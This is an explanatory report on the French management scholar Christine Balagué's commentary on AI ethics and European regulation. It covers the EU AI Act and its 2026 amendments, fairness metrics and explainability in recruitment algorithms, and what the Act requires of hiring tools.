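# Christine Balagué on European AI regulation and the EU AI Act

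## Who is Christine Balagué, and which European rules does her commentary concern?

Christine Balagué is a French professor of management who studies the effects of artificial intelligence on society. She teaches at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School and founded Good in Tech, a research chair on responsible digital technology that later became a research network. Her comments on European regulation concern the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and the ethical and political debate that led to it. All her comments that can be dated were made before the Act was adopted in 2024. They may not apply to the current text, because the bill changed before it became law and the EU amended the Act again in July 2026.

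### Career and public posts

Balagué's background is in statistics and marketing rather than law. Her online CV, *Christine Balague*, lists a master's degree in econometrics and statistics from ENSAE (1993) and a doctorate in management from the business school HEC Paris (2005). It gives her research topics as ethics and responsibility in AI, and the modelling of consumer behaviour in digital environments.

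Her most prominent public post was vice-president of the National Digital Council, whose members the French president appoints and which advises the government. She took the post in 2013 and left in 2015 or 2016. Her CV lists both end dates, while *Christine Balagué*, a biography on the financial news site Risk.net, lists 2016. During those years the council published reports on subjects including net neutrality, e-health, digital inclusion and the neutrality of online platforms. These reports are poor evidence of what she thinks about the AI Act because they are collective documents and predate the first European texts on AI by several years.

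From 2015 to 2018, Balagué sat on CERNA, the research-ethics committee of Allistène, an alliance of French research institutions in digital science. She has been a member of the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces ministry. The AI Act does not cover that committee's field, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military and defence purposes. In 2024, the year the Act became law, she was a non-resident fellow of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

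### Good in Tech

The chair launched publicly on 12 September 2019, hosted by Institut Mines-Télécom and Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social sciences. Its two directors at launch were Balagué and Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, then dean of Sciences Po's School of Management and Innovation. *Good In Tech*, a project page from Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research network in finance and economics, dates the chair's formal creation to 27 May 2019 and its end to 31 March 2025. The page also lists the sociologist Dominique Cardon, of Sciences Po, with Balagué in the scientific team.

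The chair's programme had four research areas:

- **Responsible digital innovation.** Researchers were to define the concept and develop ways of measuring it in companies.
- **Technology that is "responsible by design".** The aim was to build transparency, explainability and non-discrimination into algorithms from the start.
- **"Reinventing the future".** This area set a plurality of possible digital societies against the single destiny that the programme associates with Silicon Valley transhumanism.
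- **Governance.** Researchers were to study the levels at which rules can operate, which the programme gives as Europe, the nation and the company.

The governance area is closest to the AI Act. Its stated purpose was to defend and develop a European model of responsible technology as an alternative to the American and Chinese models. It also rested on the economic premise that users accept responsible technologies more readily, so responsibility can enlarge a market. These are the aims of an institution with two directors and several partners. They are consistent with what Balagué has said under her own name, but they are not quotations from her.

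Companies paid for much of this work. Institut Mines-Télécom's *3 IMT Schools establish Good in Tech Chair* announces five corporate supporters but names six, the number Balagué gives in her CV. The six are the insurer AG2R La Mondiale, the standards body Afnor, the IT services firm CGI, the food group Danone, the digital consultancy Fabernovel and the asset manager Sycomore. The later list of partners on the Institut Louis Bachelier page has CGI and Artefact, a data consultancy. An earlier chair of hers, on social networks and connected objects, received money from Huawei, Seb and Medtronic.

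This is relevant to her views on what companies should do for themselves, though nothing in the record suggests that a funder shaped them. Afnor's presence is particularly relevant because it is France's national standards organisation, and the AI Act relies heavily on technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements.

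### From guidelines to law

The European Commission began with ethics. In April 2019 an expert group that it had appointed published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set out seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
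6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

None of this was binding, so a company could adopt the list, adapt it or ignore it. The guidelines take an approach to ethics based on broad principles, which Balagué later criticised as hard to apply.

The Commission moved towards legislation in February 2020 with a white paper, a document that sets out policy options for consultation. It proposed binding requirements only for high-risk uses of AI. A use would generally count as high-risk if both the sector and the particular application were likely to cause significant harm. But the white paper treated AI in hiring as high-risk in every case, because of what is at stake for the individual and because the EU already had law on equality in employment.

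A full legislative proposal followed in April 2021. It kept the risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the harm a use of AI could do. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated for three years. ChatGPT appeared midway through that period, and the legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original text. The final Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

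### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, as European Commission's *AI Act*, the official overview, explains.

| Level | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Social scoring |
| High | Detailed requirements before and after sale | CV-sorting software |
| Limited | Duty to inform people | Labelling of deepfakes |
| Minimal or none | No specific duties | Spam filters |

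Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk systems, and they cover data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check carried out by the provider or an outside body, depending on the type of system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and it has lighter duties. In hiring, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer an employer. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), a summary of the adopted law, describes the recruitment category broadly, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

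General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. Their providers must respect EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning harms large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

### The digital omnibus

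Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the 2024 timetable, but by the autumn of 2025 the technical standards were late, and several governments were late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies that the system needs. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the "digital omnibus", to deal with these delays. The central idea of the European Commission's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025) was to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save roughly €297 million to €433 million.

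The proposal became law with changes. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, after reaching agreement with the Council, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

The legislators set two fixed dates instead of a start date that depended on standards. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to meet the high-risk requirements only once its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an old CV-sorting tool for some time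 after December 2027 without the tool having to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Another amendment weakens the duty on "AI literacy". The original Act obliged companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, whereas they now have to take measures to support its development. The legislators also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and widened the circumstances in which companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The last change matters for fair machine learning, the family of technical methods that Balagué discusses in her slides, because it is difficult to measure how an algorithm treats a group without knowing who belongs to it.

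National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against reading the amendment as a broad pause, and the official calendar bears this out. According to European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the position in early December 2026 is as follows:

- **Bans.** Eight have applied since February 2025, and the new one on sexual deepfakes and abuse material since 2 December 2026.
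- **General-purpose models.** Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.
- **Transparency.** The main duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate synthetic content had until 2 December to make their output detectable as artificial.
- **High-risk systems.** The main requirements do not yet apply.

The AI Act's rules on recruitment software, the part closest to Balagué's research, are law but will not take practical effect for another year.

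### Where her statements fall on this timeline

| Date | European rules | Balagué's record |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ethics guidelines (April) | Interview with *I'MTech*; launch of Good in Tech (September) |
| 2020–2021 | White paper, then legislative proposal | No dated statement found |
| 2022 | Negotiations on the bill | Joint article on AI fairness with Jean-Marie John-Mathews and Dominique Cardon |
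| Between 2022 and mid-2024 | Negotiations on the bill | Slides on the "future" AI Act |
| Mid-2024 to December 2026 | Act in force, then amended | No dated statement on the Act found |

The 2019 interview with the research magazine of Institut Mines-Télécom is her fullest known statement on innovation, company self-governance and law. No bill existed at the time, so anything she said there about European rules concerns a policy still being formed, and quoting it as a verdict on the Act would be a mistake.

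Balagué's slide presentation *De l'éthique de l'IA à la future régulation de l'IA act*, available from the French labour ministry's research department, comes closest to direct commentary on the Act. The slides are undated, but they call the Act a "projet de loi" (a bill) and cite work from 2022, so they date from between that year and the law's adoption. Balagué puts the bill under the heading of solutions to the ethical problems of AI and gives another slide to its requirements for high-risk systems. This is good evidence that she saw legislation as part of the answer, but it gives little indication of whether she thought this particular bill was well made. The slides also cannot cover anything that Parliament and the Council settled afterwards.

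Two smaller items show Balagué's interest in the subject but add no position. The one-line abstract of her *Pourquoi développer une intelligence artificielle responsable*, whose date is uncertain, is the question of how big tech should be regulated. *Les webinaires mensuels de la Chaire Good in Tech*, a programme from her research laboratory, LITEM, lists a talk by her on ChatGPT from the researchers' point of view, alongside speakers from CGI and Artefact. She must have given the talk after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the title alone doesn't show whether she discussed regulation.

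General web and news searches found no dated statement by Balagué from 2023 to 2026 on the AI Act, its rules for general-purpose models or the omnibus. The searches did not cover newspaper and broadcast archives, transcripts of parliamentary hearings or the Good in Tech site. Given her public roles, she may well have commented there, so her view of the final law is unknown.

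## Why does she find ethical principles and technical corrections insufficient?

Balagué's slides for the French labour ministry divide the ethics of AI into three phases. First, organisations wrote general principles. Then computer scientists looked for technical answers, including ways to reduce discrimination by algorithms and to explain their results. The third phase combines computer science with the social sciences to rethink how people design AI. Balagué presents the phases as a progression, although organisations still publish principles and researchers still develop fairness tools.

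Most of the objections in the slides are one line long, often with a citation. The fuller reasoning is in the works she cites and in a 2022 article she wrote with Jean-Marie John-Mathews and Dominique Cardon.

### The objections to principles

Balagué argues that an ethics of general principles is theoretical and hard to apply, and that it ignores both the particular features of each AI model and the context in which people develop it. She also warns of side effects when top-down measures dominate, but doesn't name any.

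One of the two works she cites, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, compares AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had real influence. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient legal duties. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and penalties such as the loss of a licence. AI developers have much less of all this. Two companies can therefore both promise "fairness" but disagree about what it means, and build systems that treat the same applicant differently. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that ethics codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

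Balagué questions whether ethical principles suit a given system. She doesn't list lack of enforcement among her objections. The AI Act could therefore have the same problems, because a law can impose penalties and still be general and top-down. The text of her slides doesn't explain how the European bill would avoid them.

The text also does not apply these objections to the Commission's ethics guidelines. The comparison is a reasonable inference, since Mittelstadt names the expert group that wrote the guidelines as an example of the approach he criticises.

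The guidelines partly answer the objection about context. They come with a list of questions for companies to ask about their own systems, which the expert group said must be "tailored to the specific use case and context", as quoted in the online guide *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*. More than 350 stakeholders tested the list in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and their feedback showed where it still needed tailoring. The final version, published in July 2020, again let companies adapt it, as Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted. This allows for context, but it leaves the difficult judgements to companies that have an interest in the answer.

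The charge that principles are hard to apply fits the guidelines better. *Trustworthy AI assessment list feedback* (2019), a response to the trial, argued that a start-up with a few staff would struggle to use the list, partly because it mixed general questions about product design with questions specific to AI. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, a guide to the final list, recommends a team that includes data scientists, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Few start-ups have all these people, though such a team is close to what Balagué wants from the third phase.

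Defenders of principles accept much of this. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, describes a large gap between principles and practice but argues that people would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) gives principles a more specific use by having internal auditors check a system against its company's declared principles before release. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, the auditor has a standard to hold it to. I find this a good answer to the claim that principles are useless in practice, but the auditor still has to decide what counts as unfair bias in a particular system.

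### How fair machine learning works

In fair machine learning, the developer replaces a general promise of fairness with a mathematical definition of their choice and adjusts the algorithm to meet it. Balagué's slides list three ways to do this: changing the training data, adding a constraint while the algorithm learns, or moving the thresholds at which it makes a decision.

The slides also list five definitions of fairness, which can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate algorithm selects exactly those 80 people. Its true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants it selects, is 100% for both sexes. But it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6.

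An employer that wanted equal selection rates for the same 80 jobs could choose 40 men and 40 women. All 40 men but only 30 of the women would be qualified. The table compares the two selections.

| Measure | What it compares between men and women | 50 men, 30 women | 40 men, 40 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rates | 50% and 30%: unequal | 40% and 40%: equal |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of selection rates, ideally close to 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
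| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | 100% and 100%: equal | 80% and 100%: unequal |
| Equalized odds | True positive rates, and the share of unqualified applicants selected | Both equal | Both unequal |
| Predictive rate parity | Share of those selected who are qualified | 100% and 100%: equal | 100% and 75%: unequal |

No selection can satisfy all five measures here, because the proportion of qualified applicants differs between the two groups. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most for this job, since that can't be worked out mathematically.

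### The objections to fairness corrections

One of Balagué's objections is that making an algorithm fairer can make it perform worse. In the example, equal selection rates reduce the number of qualified people hired from 80 to 70. According to the 2022 article, removing applicants' addresses from the data may reduce racial discrimination, because address often correlates with race, but it may also make the algorithm less accurate if address correlates with skills. The three authors conclude that companies are unlikely to make such corrections without a binding mechanism, though they don't specify a law.

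The size of the trade-off depends on how accurately the employer's records identify qualified people. Suppose 15 more women could do the job, but past recruiters underrated people like them, so the records mark them as unqualified. The supposedly perfect algorithm then misses 15 of 45 capable women. The employer could choose 40 men and 40 women with no loss in performance if the ten extra women came from this overlooked group. *What is Fairness?*, a paper on the philosophy and mathematics of the subject, likewise argues that fairness and predictive performance can be reconciled, and that fairness requires good prediction.

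That reply weakens the objection about performance but strengthens the one about lost context. The fairness measures use the same records as the algorithm, so they would show a true positive rate of 100% for women and not reveal that 15 are missing. Balagué cites Selbst and colleagues, who criticize fair machine learning for leaving out the "socio-technical" environment, meaning the people and institutions around the software.

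She also objects that categories such as race and gender are too simple. A correction can reduce inequality between men and women while increasing inequality among women. If the ten extra women selected to equalize the rates all come from privileged backgrounds, poorer women are no better off. Measuring gender and race separately can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

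In her list, she even calls the corrections ineffective, again citing Selbst and colleagues. This seems too strong as a general verdict. Comparing groups is often the only way to show that an algorithm discriminates. The 2022 article mentions a recruitment tool at Amazon that disadvantaged women because it had learned from ten years of résumés in which men were over-represented. Demonstrating that disadvantage requires comparing the results for men and women. The measures are more reliable for detecting a problem than for proving that a developer has fixed it.

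### What makes an explanation usable

Balagué counts explainability among the technical answers too, but here she sets out what a good answer would look like. Her slides give four criteria, all from the point of view of the person affected:

- **Comprehensibility.** The person understands why the algorithm produced the result.
- **Actionability.** The person can do something to change the result.
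- **Generalizability.** The person can apply what they have learned to other cases.
- **Simplicity.** The explanation doesn't contain so much information that it becomes hard to understand.

She takes these from an experiment that her co-author John-Mathews reported in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) and that the Good in Tech chair funded. He asked 400 people in France, in four groups of 100, to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation. Another saw the full points system of a simple model, in which the application had scored 201 and needed more than 210.

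The other two groups received explanations of a neural network, a more complex model whose workings are hard to interpret directly. In these scenarios, the bank explained the decision only after making it. One group saw how much each factor counted for or against the application. The other learned what would have reversed the decision, such as a loan period under 12 months.

John-Mathews asked the participants how well they could use the explanation, and then tested them with two questions on each skill.

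| Explanation | Felt able to change the result (1 to 7) | Correct answers on changing it (out of 2) | Correct answers on other cases (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Full points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Weight of each factor | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Changes that would reverse the refusal | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw the weight of each factor felt more able to act than people given no explanation, but did hardly any better on the test. They knew that the loan period had counted against them, but not what period would be acceptable. The points system let people work this out, because it showed that an eight-month loan scored 19 points instead of 9, which raised the total to 211. Explaining what would reverse the refusal helped people change their own result, but they were worse at predicting other cases than people given no explanation.

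A company could therefore give explanations that satisfy its customers and still leave them unable to challenge a decision. John-Mathews recommends simple models where possible, and in this case the simple model was about as accurate as the neural network. But he tested one imaginary loan with six pieces of information, and a points system for hundreds of factors would not be simple. Balagué adopts his criteria in her slides without saying whether she shares his preference for simple models.

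### "Reality" and "world"

The 2022 article *From Reality to World* is Balagué's example of the third phase. It borrows the distinction between "reality" and the "world" from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski. "Reality" is the social order that institutions maintain through stable categories, such as gender, qualifications and job titles. The "world" is everything that happens, including what those categories miss. A "reality test", such as an exam or a job interview, ranks people by accepted criteria, and people can use the same kind of criteria to call the result unfair.

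Fair machine learning stays within "reality" in this sense, because it compares established groups. The authors observe that some researchers now try to escape the limits of these groups by collecting far more data. They contrast an older German set of credit records, which describes 1,000 applicants with 20 variables each, with a newer set from a Chinese lending study, which includes shopping records, phone use, movements and social media activity. In the Chinese study, the extra data made lending fairer to people with lower incomes and less education.

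People then lose the means to criticise the result. A rejected applicant can understand and dispute a rule about qualifications much more easily than a pattern that a neural network has found in thousands of purchases and phone calls. The paper borrows Boltanski's term "complex domination" for a system in which experts keep changing a test that only they can understand. It argues that the new methods confuse the world with reality by treating a huge collection of data as if it were life itself.

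Their solution is to build a "critical space" alongside the algorithm, where people can investigate and debate how it works. They illustrate it with an imaginary recruitment tool that analyses videos of interviews and candidates' purchases:

1. The designers break down the objective. They ask what a "good" candidate is and who decides.
2. Participants change the input data, such as a candidate's purchases, and see whether the decision changes.
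3. They repeat this until a pattern appears, and give it a name. The tool might, for example, treat people who smile and shop impulsively as a distinct group.
4. They find out who these people are and debate whether an employer may legitimately use such a category.

The authors want shared responsibility, by which they mean that as many people as possible take part, including users, data scientists, ethicists and product managers. External auditors and ethics committees could also have a role.

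This approach addresses the problem of context better than another fairness measure would, because it can uncover forms of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. It is weaker on accountability, because the four steps include no rule for settling disagreements and "shared" responsibility could leave a rejected candidate unsure whom to hold responsible. The article describes the approach as mainly speculative and acknowledges that it relies on tools for inspecting neural networks that were still experimental. It also concedes that the approach might be too flexible, and it calls for companies to support it with a review process that uses a charter of principles. Principles therefore still have a role, even though the article rejects them as a sufficient basis for AI ethics.

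### What changed between 2017 and 2022

Balagué was less critical of principles in her 2017 talk on health algorithms, *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé*. She presented the four classic principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) as universal values and raised no objection to them. She also went through the recommendations of CERNA, the research-ethics committee on which she sat, including one that developers should not store variables such as ethnicity, sex or age where these could lead to discrimination. That advice is hard to reconcile with the group comparisons used in fair machine learning.

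The change may be smaller than it looks. Her subject in 2017 was medicine, where Mittelstadt thinks principles have worked best, and she was already arguing that technical choices contain value judgements. A scan-reading algorithm that misses fewer cancers will usually raise more false alarms, so its designer has to decide how many of each to tolerate. She noted that doctors prefer false alarms to missed cases, while scientists prefer the opposite.

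She also already doubted that transparency was a complete solution. In her slides, she warned that revealing only part of an algorithm can remove important context, and that the ideal of transparency can serve a market-centred politics that favours deregulation and self-regulation. The later work on explanations makes the first point more precise by testing what people can do with the information they receive.

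Balagué raised the same concerns in other work from these years. The abstract of her talk *Enjeux de la transparence des algorithmes* (2018) names opacity, bias and discrimination as ethical problems. The abstract of her seminar *The challenge of responsible AI* (2019) adds to these the opinions that designers build into algorithms. Her 2021 book chapter of the same title examines the harms of AI and existing attempts to deal with them, with examples from the 2020 CES technology show in Las Vegas. In a review of the book, the marketing scholar Charles Hofacker singled out her treatment of opacity and of ethnic and racial discrimination.

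The chapter is more practical than the 2022 article. It offers guidelines for managers and measures for corporate social responsibility, so despite her doubts about fairness metrics, she did not reject measurement altogether. Balagué deposited the chapter's record in a French research archive in August 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

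## What does her study of recruitment algorithms show about the AI Act?

Balagué's slides for the labour ministry also report a study of how companies handle these problems, based on 20 interviews with people who design recruitment algorithms at start-ups and large companies. The designers took discrimination seriously and tried to prevent it, mostly by deleting data such as age and sex. None mentioned fair machine learning or explainability, and they disagreed about who is responsible for a tool's effects.

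The findings are relevant to the AI Act because the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Balagué does not compare them with the Act's individual rules, so the comparisons below are inferences from the text of the final law, not her views.

### What the designers worried about

These recruitment tools typically split a CV into blocks and match each block with the job advertisement. Some measure the distance between concepts, so that experience at the bank BNP counts as close to "finance". The tools produce a score, a ranked list or a suggested career path. Balagué points out that these results stand for qualities the software cannot observe directly, such as competence, employability or being the "best candidate".

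Discrimination was a major concern for the designers, especially at the matching stage. They mentioned sex, year of birth, neighbourhood, disability, illness and pregnancy, but also gaps in a CV and frequent changes of job. They thought an algorithm could amplify a recruiter's existing bias and reject people with unusual careers. A less obvious risk was that a job advertisement in French might favour candidates whose profiles are in French, because language models compare texts more easily within one language than across two.

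They also worried about breaching data protection law and about poor data, including bad photographs, unreliable labelling by outside annotators and too few representative cases. They feared "cloning", in which the algorithm looks for people whose careers resemble those of past recruits. A tool that learns from past data also has little information about new occupations.

Balagué lists four risks that appear in the research literature but that no designer raised: data security, weak anonymisation, the opacity of the systems, and the opinions built into algorithms. The first omission is only partial, because the designers did worry about how they stored CVs. Overlooking weak anonymisation matters more, because several of their remedies depend on anonymous CVs, and a list of employers and dates can identify someone even without a name or photograph.

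The slides do not show how many designers mentioned each remedy, so the number could be anywhere from one to fifteen. They also omit how Balagué chose the interviewees and what she asked them. The designers had reason to describe their own products favourably, and the study included no audits of the systems. Some designers may also test for fairness without having mentioned it.

No journal article on the interviews has been found. The best candidate for a fuller account is *Intelligence artificielle et recrutement* (Legros, 2023), a 77-page Good in Tech report on recruitment algorithms and responsible practices, but its catalogue entry does not mention the 20 interviews. The slides may come from a ministry seminar on regulating AI in recruitment, held on 10 October 2023, since Balagué's subject fits its theme. Chagny spoke at that session (*Le dialogue social comme forme de régulation « bottom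 up » de l'IA*, 2023).

### Why deleting variables is not enough

The designers' main remedy was to exclude age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood from the decision. Some also excluded career gaps, job changes, pregnancy, illness and disability. They cleaned the training data so that the algorithm could not learn from these variables, and let recruiters handle applications anonymously.

A recruitment tool can disadvantage women even after its designer deletes sex from the data. Suppose 50 men and 50 women, all equally able, apply for a job. Five of the men and 20 of the women have a career gap of more than a year, and the tool has learned from past recruiters who rejected people with such gaps. Without data on sex, the tool still accepts 45 men and only 30 women, because the career gap is a proxy for sex, meaning a variable that carries information about it.

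Deleting career gaps would solve this case, but a CV contains many other proxies. Hickok (2020) recounts in *Why was your job application rejected* that Amazon's experimental tool marked down applications containing the word "women's". Deleting data can also hide the problem, because a company with no record of applicants' sex cannot see that its tool accepts, for example, 90% of men and 60% of women.

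Another remedy was to replace yes-or-no criteria with a score, which the designers thought would let through a wider range of people. This is plausible, since a candidate without a required diploma would fail a yes-or-no criterion but might still score well overall. But a recruiter with 400 applications and time to read 20 would read only the highest-scoring ones, so the score would also work as a filter.

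The remedies for poor data and for cloning are hard to combine. Designers collected many past decisions, with reasons for refusal and feedback from candidates, to make their data more representative. They tried to avoid cloning by using algorithms that do not rely on historical data. The slides do not show whether any company tried both.

Balagué names three solutions that none of the designers mentioned: fair machine learning, explainability, and reflection on the categories themselves. The technical methods were already documented by September 2023, when *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* surveyed research on fairness measures and corrections made specifically for hiring.

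Some large employers have since described a more ambitious approach. Polytechnique Insights' *AI Act: what are the implications for sensitive sectors in Europe?* (2025) reports that the French telecoms company Orange uses AI to process more than two million applications a year, with fairness-aware algorithms, audits and human validation of the results. The article credits this with improving gender diversity in technical roles, but gives no figures and refers readers to Orange's website. This is much stronger evidence that Orange now talks about fairness methods than that the methods work.

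### What the final Act requires of recruitment tools

Balagué presents two slides on the European bill right after the interviews, and regulation is the only solution she offers in them. The order suggests that she saw law as a response to what companies were failing to do on their own, but in the text of the slides she does not assess any individual provision or connect any requirement to a problem from the interviews.

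Annex III of the Act lists software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them using personal data. A tool that scores candidates should therefore count as high-risk, while one that only converts CVs to a standard layout might not. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

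The Act then divides the duties between the provider, here the software company, and the deployer, here the employer.

| Subject | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examine the data for bias and act on what it finds (Article 10) | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26) |
| Information | Give the employer usable instructions, including the tool's limits (Article 13) | Tell candidates that it is using the tool (Article 26) |
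| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it (Article 14) | Assign competent people with the authority to do so (Article 26) |
| Records | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Individual decisions | No direct duty to the candidate | Explain the decision on request (Article 86) |

Article 10 requires more than the designers described. The software company must look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. A company that only deleted sex from its data would struggle to show that it had done this, because the career gap would still be there.

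But the Act does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use. Technical standards may narrow the choice, so it matters who writes them. Chagny, a researcher at the French institute IRES, warned in 2023 that trade unions were under-represented in the standards bodies.

EU law gives its strictest protection to special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A company could therefore keep data on sex and age separately to test for bias, subject to the ordinary rules on personal data. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to correct bias in exceptional cases, and the 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for this, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The law now favours keeping some sensitive data under safeguards over the designers' habit of deleting all of it.

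The rules on bias may do little for people with unusual careers. The law doesn't protect a former musician from discrimination based on her career when she applies for an office job. If the tool ranks her low because few past recruits were musicians, that could be a poor prediction without being illegal discrimination. The designers recognised this risk, and the Act mostly leaves them to deal with it.

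Article 10 of the AI Act requires the software company to state its assumptions about what its data are supposed to measure. If a tool uses past hiring decisions as a measure of competence, the company has to say so. It also has to explain in the technical documentation what the tool optimises for. These rules reveal some of the opinions embedded in the tool's categories, but mainly to the authorities. Candidates have no right to see the file or to take part in deciding what a "good" candidate is, as Balagué and her co-authors wanted them to.

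Employees' representatives do not gain much either. Article 26 requires employers to inform them before using a high-risk system on workers, but it does not give them a say, and this duty does not cover job applicants, who are not yet workers. Chagny (2025), in *Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, concludes that the Act gives representatives few rights, although they can use its provisions on information and training as leverage.

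### What a rejected candidate can find out

The Act makes the clearest difference on explainability, which the designers did not mention. Under Article 86, a person can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have significantly affected the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a job opportunity through alleged discrimination should qualify.

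The article does not require the employer to say what would have changed the result. An employer could tell a candidate that the tool gave her a low score mainly because of her work history, without revealing that her 13-month gap was too long and an 11-month gap would have been acceptable. That answer might satisfy the law but not Balagué's test that people should be able to act on an explanation.

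Under the AI Act, candidates can complain to the authority that supervises the market if they think someone has broken the Act. The right to contest a decision comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and covers only decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects. Polytechnique Insights therefore overstates the Act when it describes it as giving candidates a right to contest AI-based outcomes.

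The safer reading is that candidates cannot use the right to an explanation until 2 December 2027. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make recruitment tools high-risk do not apply until that date. The timing is unclear because the 2026 delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, while the right is in a different chapter and so could, on paper, have applied since August 2026.

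The Act's rules on human oversight leave a more practical gap. They require that a competent person be able to interpret and overrule the tool's results, but not that anyone read every application. If a recruiter opens only the top 20 of 400 ranked CVs, she can overrule the tool on those 20 but is unlikely to notice a mistake about the candidate ranked 350th. Employers could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of low-ranked applications, though the Act does not specifically require it.

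### Who is responsible?

Balagué describes the designers' answers on responsibility as "un renvoi des responsabilités", a passing of responsibility from one party to another.

Some respondents said the designer has to restrict what the algorithm can do because recruiters have unconscious biases. They said the designer also has to check certain requests with a lawyer, such as a request to blacklist individuals.

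Other answers place responsibility on the recruiter, who decides what to anonymise, which reasons for refusal are acceptable and whether candidates get feedback. On this view, it is also up to the recruiter, not the designer, to judge whether a candidate is likeable.

The most surprising answer was that the algorithm itself is ethical and responsible. The argument was that it takes no account of looks, treats a cleaning job in the same way as a post for a top expert, and can be used to increase diversity. These may be real advantages over a biased recruiter, but they do not make software responsible. As *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* explains, a responsible agent has to be aware of the moral nature of an action and able to make moral judgements. The career-gap example also shows that an algorithm can apply the same rule to every CV and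 still put women at a disadvantage.

The other two answers are easier to reconcile, because the designer and the recruiter control different things. The same article describes a "position principle", under which the people able to prevent a harm have a duty to do so. The designer can test the training data, while only the employer can decide how many CVs its staff read. The Act roughly follows this logic, giving duties to both companies and none to the algorithm. Under Article 25, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk tool, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

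Responsibility is harder to assign when the employer uses only the software's ordinary settings. Suppose the software lets each employer choose its own grounds for refusal, and one selects "career gap of more than a year". The employer has followed the instructions and the tool has worked as designed, but fewer women get interviews. The software company should have foreseen this, since Article 9 requires it to manage foreseeable risks, including misuse. The employer may have broken discrimination law. Each can still blame the other, and a rejected candidate may not know whose choice led to the rejection.

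Most private employers do not have to look for such effects before using a recruitment tool. Article 27 requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but for recruitment tools it applies only to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. A town hall that buys a CV-ranking tool would have to consider which groups the tool might harm, while a supermarket chain using the same tool would not.

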